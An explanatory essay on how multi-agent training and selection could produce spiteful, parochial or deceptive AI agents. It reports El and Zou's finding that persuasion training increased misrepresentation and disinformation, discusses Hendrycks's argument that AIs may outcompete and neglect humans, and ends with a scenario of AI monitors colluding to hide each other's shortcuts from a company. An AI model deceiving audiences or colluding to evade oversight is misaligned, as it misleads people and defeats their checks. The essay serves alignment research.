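Spite can also help an agent by making others back down. Suppose two players each either demand 3 points or yield. If only one demands, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both demand, each loses 1, and if both yield, they share the 3 points. A player that values each point the other loses at half a point of its own should always demand. Even against another demander, demanding is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 to it, while yielding is worth 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. A selfish player who knows this should yield, because 0 is better than −1, and the spiteful player then gets all 3 points.

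If preferences are visible, selfish players will yield to a spiteful one, who then scores 3 each time. Selfish players can average at most 1.5 against one another, so spite spreads while it is rare. It cannot take over completely, because two spiteful players each lose a point when they meet. So letting agents inspect each other's reward functions, which can help cooperation get started in the donation game, could help spite get started in this one.

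Even fully cooperative training may leave agents vengeful. Suppose every agent helps until its partner refuses once, and then never helps that partner again. If no agent ever refuses, none ever punishes, so agents that would forgive after one round score the same as agents that would never forgive, and selection favors neither. The difference would appear only later, perhaps when someone makes an innocent mistake.

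Macé and colleagues propose that developers select agents on absolute performance, give them some reward for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They also suggest searching for situations that provoke spite and penalising it there. Developers would then need to tell spite from reasonable punishment, since an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit.

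Their work is conceptual and includes no experiments. They hope that reducing spite could limit the damage even if an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend, because agents tend to protect their preferences from change. But this requires motives that form early in training to survive into the finished system, and the researchers are not confident that they do. They also acknowledge that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful, but expect this effect to be small.

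### Loyalty to one's own group

Scoring whole groups, one of the remedies for selfishness, removes the reason to harm members of one's own group. But if the trainer ranks the groups against each other, the same arithmetic applies between groups. With ten groups, a group benefits from harming a rival when the rival loses more than nine times as much as the attacker. With two groups, the rival only has to lose more than the attacker. Wang and colleagues' agents shared a reward network within each game and never met another group during it, so selection could neither favour nor discourage hostility to outsiders.

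In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated a population in which groups could fight. As *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* explains, their model gives each agent two independent preferences. Altruistic agents contribute to their group's public goods at a loss to themselves. Parochial agents avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke harmful conflicts with them, while tolerant agents do not. Altruism towards insiders and hostility to outsiders could evolve together in this model, a combination that researchers call parochial altruism. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes its two parts as "in-group love" and "out-group hate".

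A made-up example shows how hostility to other groups and willingness to sacrifice for one's own group can support each other. Suppose two groups of ten fight over a prize of 100 points, which the winners share equally. Each member who fights loses 1 point and raises the group's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Each fighter therefore adds 5 points to the group's expected winnings, but their own share of that is only half a point, less than the point they lose. Without hostile members there would be no war for such fighters to help win, and a hostile group without willing fighters would usually lose.

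Researchers dispute how much this process shaped human beings. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* reports that studies of real societies have found mixed evidence that the two traits occur together. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes rival theories in which humans became cooperative because they needed help raising young or finding food. If those theories are right, cooperation does not require an enemy, and the human precedent is more encouraging for training AI systems this way. Choi and Bowles's result would still be a warning for anyone whose training environment resembles their model, as a league of competing teams might.

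Learning agents can come to favour their own group even without selection or war. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) simulated agents that belonged to arbitrary groups and learned from experience whom to trust in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents tended to see outsiders as all alike, so one outsider's defection lowered their opinion of the whole group, while an insider's defection lowered their opinion only of that individual. Agents with this bias soon strongly favoured insiders, although they had no preference about either group's welfare. The model predicts that rewarding cooperation more would reduce the favouritism.

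An AI system could easily make the same mistake about humans. If it had dealt with thousands of artificial agents and only a few people, it would have good evidence about particular agents but might generalise from one dishonest person to all humans.

In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, Volkmer and Alsabah (2022) built agents with needs for group affiliation, certainty and competence. The agents became altruistic towards their own group and hostile to the other. Adding a bias against outsiders made the agents attack the other group more and also made each group more united. A developer who measured only unity within the group would have counted this as an improvement. In some circumstances, though, agents from hostile groups became close friends.

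The designers gave these agents their needs and the bias, so the simulation does not show that selection would produce either. To test Choi and Bowles's theory more closely, researchers could evolve intrinsic rewards in groups of reinforcement learners that could trade with or attack one another. None of the experiments described so far did this.

### Winning approval by deception

Competition can also harm people who are not competing at all. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The procedure was a simple form of selection:

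1. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, explain what they think of the two messages and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought.

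The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training with text feedback, they won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for various kinds of misconduct, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
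| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter even though the model became more popular.

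El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, a substantial rise from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Qwen's 40 per cent increase in product misrepresentation amounts to about four more sales pitches in 1,024 and could easily be chance. El and Zou also compared the trained models with untrained ones rather than with copies trained on randomly chosen messages, so further training alone may explain some of the changes.

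The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used age, education and income instead of life stories, product misrepresentation and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

A simulated audience that sees only two messages cannot look up the facts, and El and Zou point out that real people might catch and punish a lie. They also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. Its advantage with the simulated audience was almost exactly the same, so its persuasiveness carried over to humans.

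The audience's approval determined which messages the model would learn from, but the score did not include the audience's welfare. A trainer who selected agents by how much their partners liked them would face the same problem whenever the partners could not check what the agents told them. The experiment did not train agents to cooperate, however, and it does not show that either model came to want to mislead anyone.

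### Concern learned among artificial agents

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and produces agents that value one another's welfare, those agents might not care about humans. Richard Ngo had a similar worry about obedience. He thought agents trained in simulations might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents without wanting to obey humans, who are very different from them. In a world that contains only agents like itself, an agent that cares about everyone will behave the same way as one that cares only about agents like itself. Both get the same score, so selection doesn't favour the wider concern.

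It is hard to predict which of the two would emerge. People tend to assume that others will generalise as they would, and Ngo warns that this makes our guesses about artificial agents' goals too optimistic. A network could classify its partners by how quickly they respond, what signals they send or whether their points appear on the scoreboard, even though we might find it natural to extend kindness from one thinking being to another.

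An agent that cared about humans would still need to recognise when they were suffering. Yoshida and Man's agents could estimate a partner's hunger because they and their partners expressed hunger in the same way. An agent that assumed humans express suffering as it does might misread them and treat them badly despite caring about them.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that evolution would make the problem worse. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI systems are most effective and to copy successful designs. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. If competition keeps favouring such agents, it will not be enough for one developer to build an altruistic AI, because others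 will build less altruistic ones that outcompete it.

He then considers the main explanations of human cooperation and argues that they would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other rather than with us:

- Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from our help. Hendrycks compares this to our relations with ravens, with which we rarely cooperate.
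- Kin selection favours helping those who share one's inherited information. AI systems would have much more in common with each other than with us. We are more closely related to cows than to any AI, he notes, and would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.
- Group selection favours groups that work well together. Unless humans add something useful, a group made up only of AI systems will outcompete a mixed one, and competition between groups can be vicious.

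The point about reciprocity follows from the condition for helping in repeated games. If an AI gives up 1 point to help a person and the person can return only half a point's worth of help, the AI loses by helping, even if they are certain to meet again. Reputation doesn't solve this, because a self-interested AI needs a good reputation only with those who can reward or punish it. Other AI systems could reward or punish it, but they would have to care how it treated people.

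Softmax faces this difficulty too. Its *scaling alignment* describes the goal of organic alignment among "all people, both human and digital", in groups whose members depend on each other. If AI systems stop needing anything from people, we will still depend on them, but the dependence will no longer be mutual.

The argument from kinship is even stronger in training. A disposition to help other agents can spread if the agents that receive help share it and training copies them. Training does not copy humans, so helping them can spread the disposition only if the designer makes that help count towards an agent's score.

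Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would work out that they should treat us well. This requires that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, that they are good for humans, and that an AI which knows them will act on them. He thinks relying on all of this would be reckless. For example, an AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might conclude that it should replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy.

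His case is strongest for a competitive market that nobody controls. A trainer who chooses the score can select for concern that would not evolve otherwise. People have bred dogs to be friendly to humans, who are not their kin, by choosing which dogs had offspring. But the comparison holds only while humans keep that control, and El and Zou's experiment suggests that selecting for what pleases people can favour deception.

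How fast selection would remove concern for humans also depends on how much an agent gives up to act on it. An agent that gave up half its resources to help people would soon fall behind its competitors. One that gave up a thousandth might lose so little that chance differences in score mattered more, and its concern could last a long time. Whether a thousandth would be enough for us depends on how much the agent had.

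### Putting weak and human partners into training

Hendrycks's argument suggests that if humans may one day be unable to repay AI systems, agents should train in games with partners that can never repay them. One forum contributor proposed including both such partners and others that are weak but hostile, so that agents would learn not to harm even those who attack them.

Adding such partners could backfire if the trainer leaves the scoring unchanged. In the donation game, an agent loses 1 point each time it helps a partner that cannot return the help. Both learning and selection would then produce agents that identify weak partners and refuse to help them. A tit-for-tat player already comes close to this, since it helps a stranger once and stops when it gets nothing back.

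The trainer therefore has to count the weak partner's points in the helper's score, at more than a third of their value when b = 3 and c = 1. The trainer is then rewarding the helper in the partner's place, so an agent that only maximises its score will help too. Selection among intrinsic rewards might still favour agents that value the weak partner's welfare, as it favoured valuing other players' apples in Cleanup. To check, the experimenter would need to see whether agents still helped once the weak partner's points no longer counted.

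Ngo suggested including humans directly in some of the training, but he expected their time to be too expensive for more than a small part of it. Agents would then lose little by mistreating humans. If people appear in one game in a hundred and neglecting them lowers an agent's score by 2 points each time, its average score falls by only 0.02. The trainer could give those games a hundred times the weight, but agents would still have few chances to learn what people need, and they might learn a special rule for games with humans.

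Simulated people cost much less than real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a model trained on simulated customers was just as persuasive with real customers, which gives some reason to hope that other results of such training would carry over too. But persuasion is a skill, and a preference may not carry over in the same way. An agent that valued the welfare of simulated people might not value the welfare of real people, particularly if it could tell the difference.

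Varying the partners should make narrow concern harder to learn. If an agent meets partners with different designs, needs, speeds and ways of communicating, a rule such as "help those who resemble me" will often lead it to neglect partners whose welfare counts towards its score. McKee and colleagues found that agents learned more widely useful policies in varied populations, which supports this a little, though the partners differed in their social preferences rather than in what kind of being they were. A developer could keep some types of partner out of training and see whether agents helped them later. Success with several unfamiliar types would be encouraging, but a human might still differ from all of those types more than the types differed from one another.

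### Policing and collusion

Emmett Shear of Softmax has compared the remaining danger to cancer. In an exchange on Twitter, he said a body needs cells that generally try to stay aligned, and an immune system for when this fails. In a population of AI systems, other agents would detect and stop any that tried to grow without limit. The person he was talking to objected that this works only if defenders have enough of an advantage over attackers. If attacking is much easier, the defence could give people a false sense of security.

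Hendrycks likewise considers cooperative AI systems that band together against defectors. He thinks this is more promising than relying on reciprocity or kinship, but he expects every safeguard to have weaknesses and recommends combining several.

AI systems that do the policing also gain new opportunities to cooperate against people. Suppose two systems check each other's work for a company. If one overlooks a shortcut the other took, it loses a bonus of 1 point and saves the other 3 points of extra work, while the company loses 10 points. For the two systems this is the donation game, and each gains 2 points if they overlook each other's shortcuts. A system that valued the other's points at half of its own would gain 0.5 by keeping quiet. If it also valued the company's points at half of its own, keeping quiet would lose it 4.5, so it would report the shortcut.

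The company could make collusion harder by never pairing the same two systems twice and keeping their records private, so that neither could expect a favour in return. That would deter systems that cooperate only for their own benefit, but not a system that cared about other AI systems and not about people, because it would overlook the shortcut without expecting anything back.
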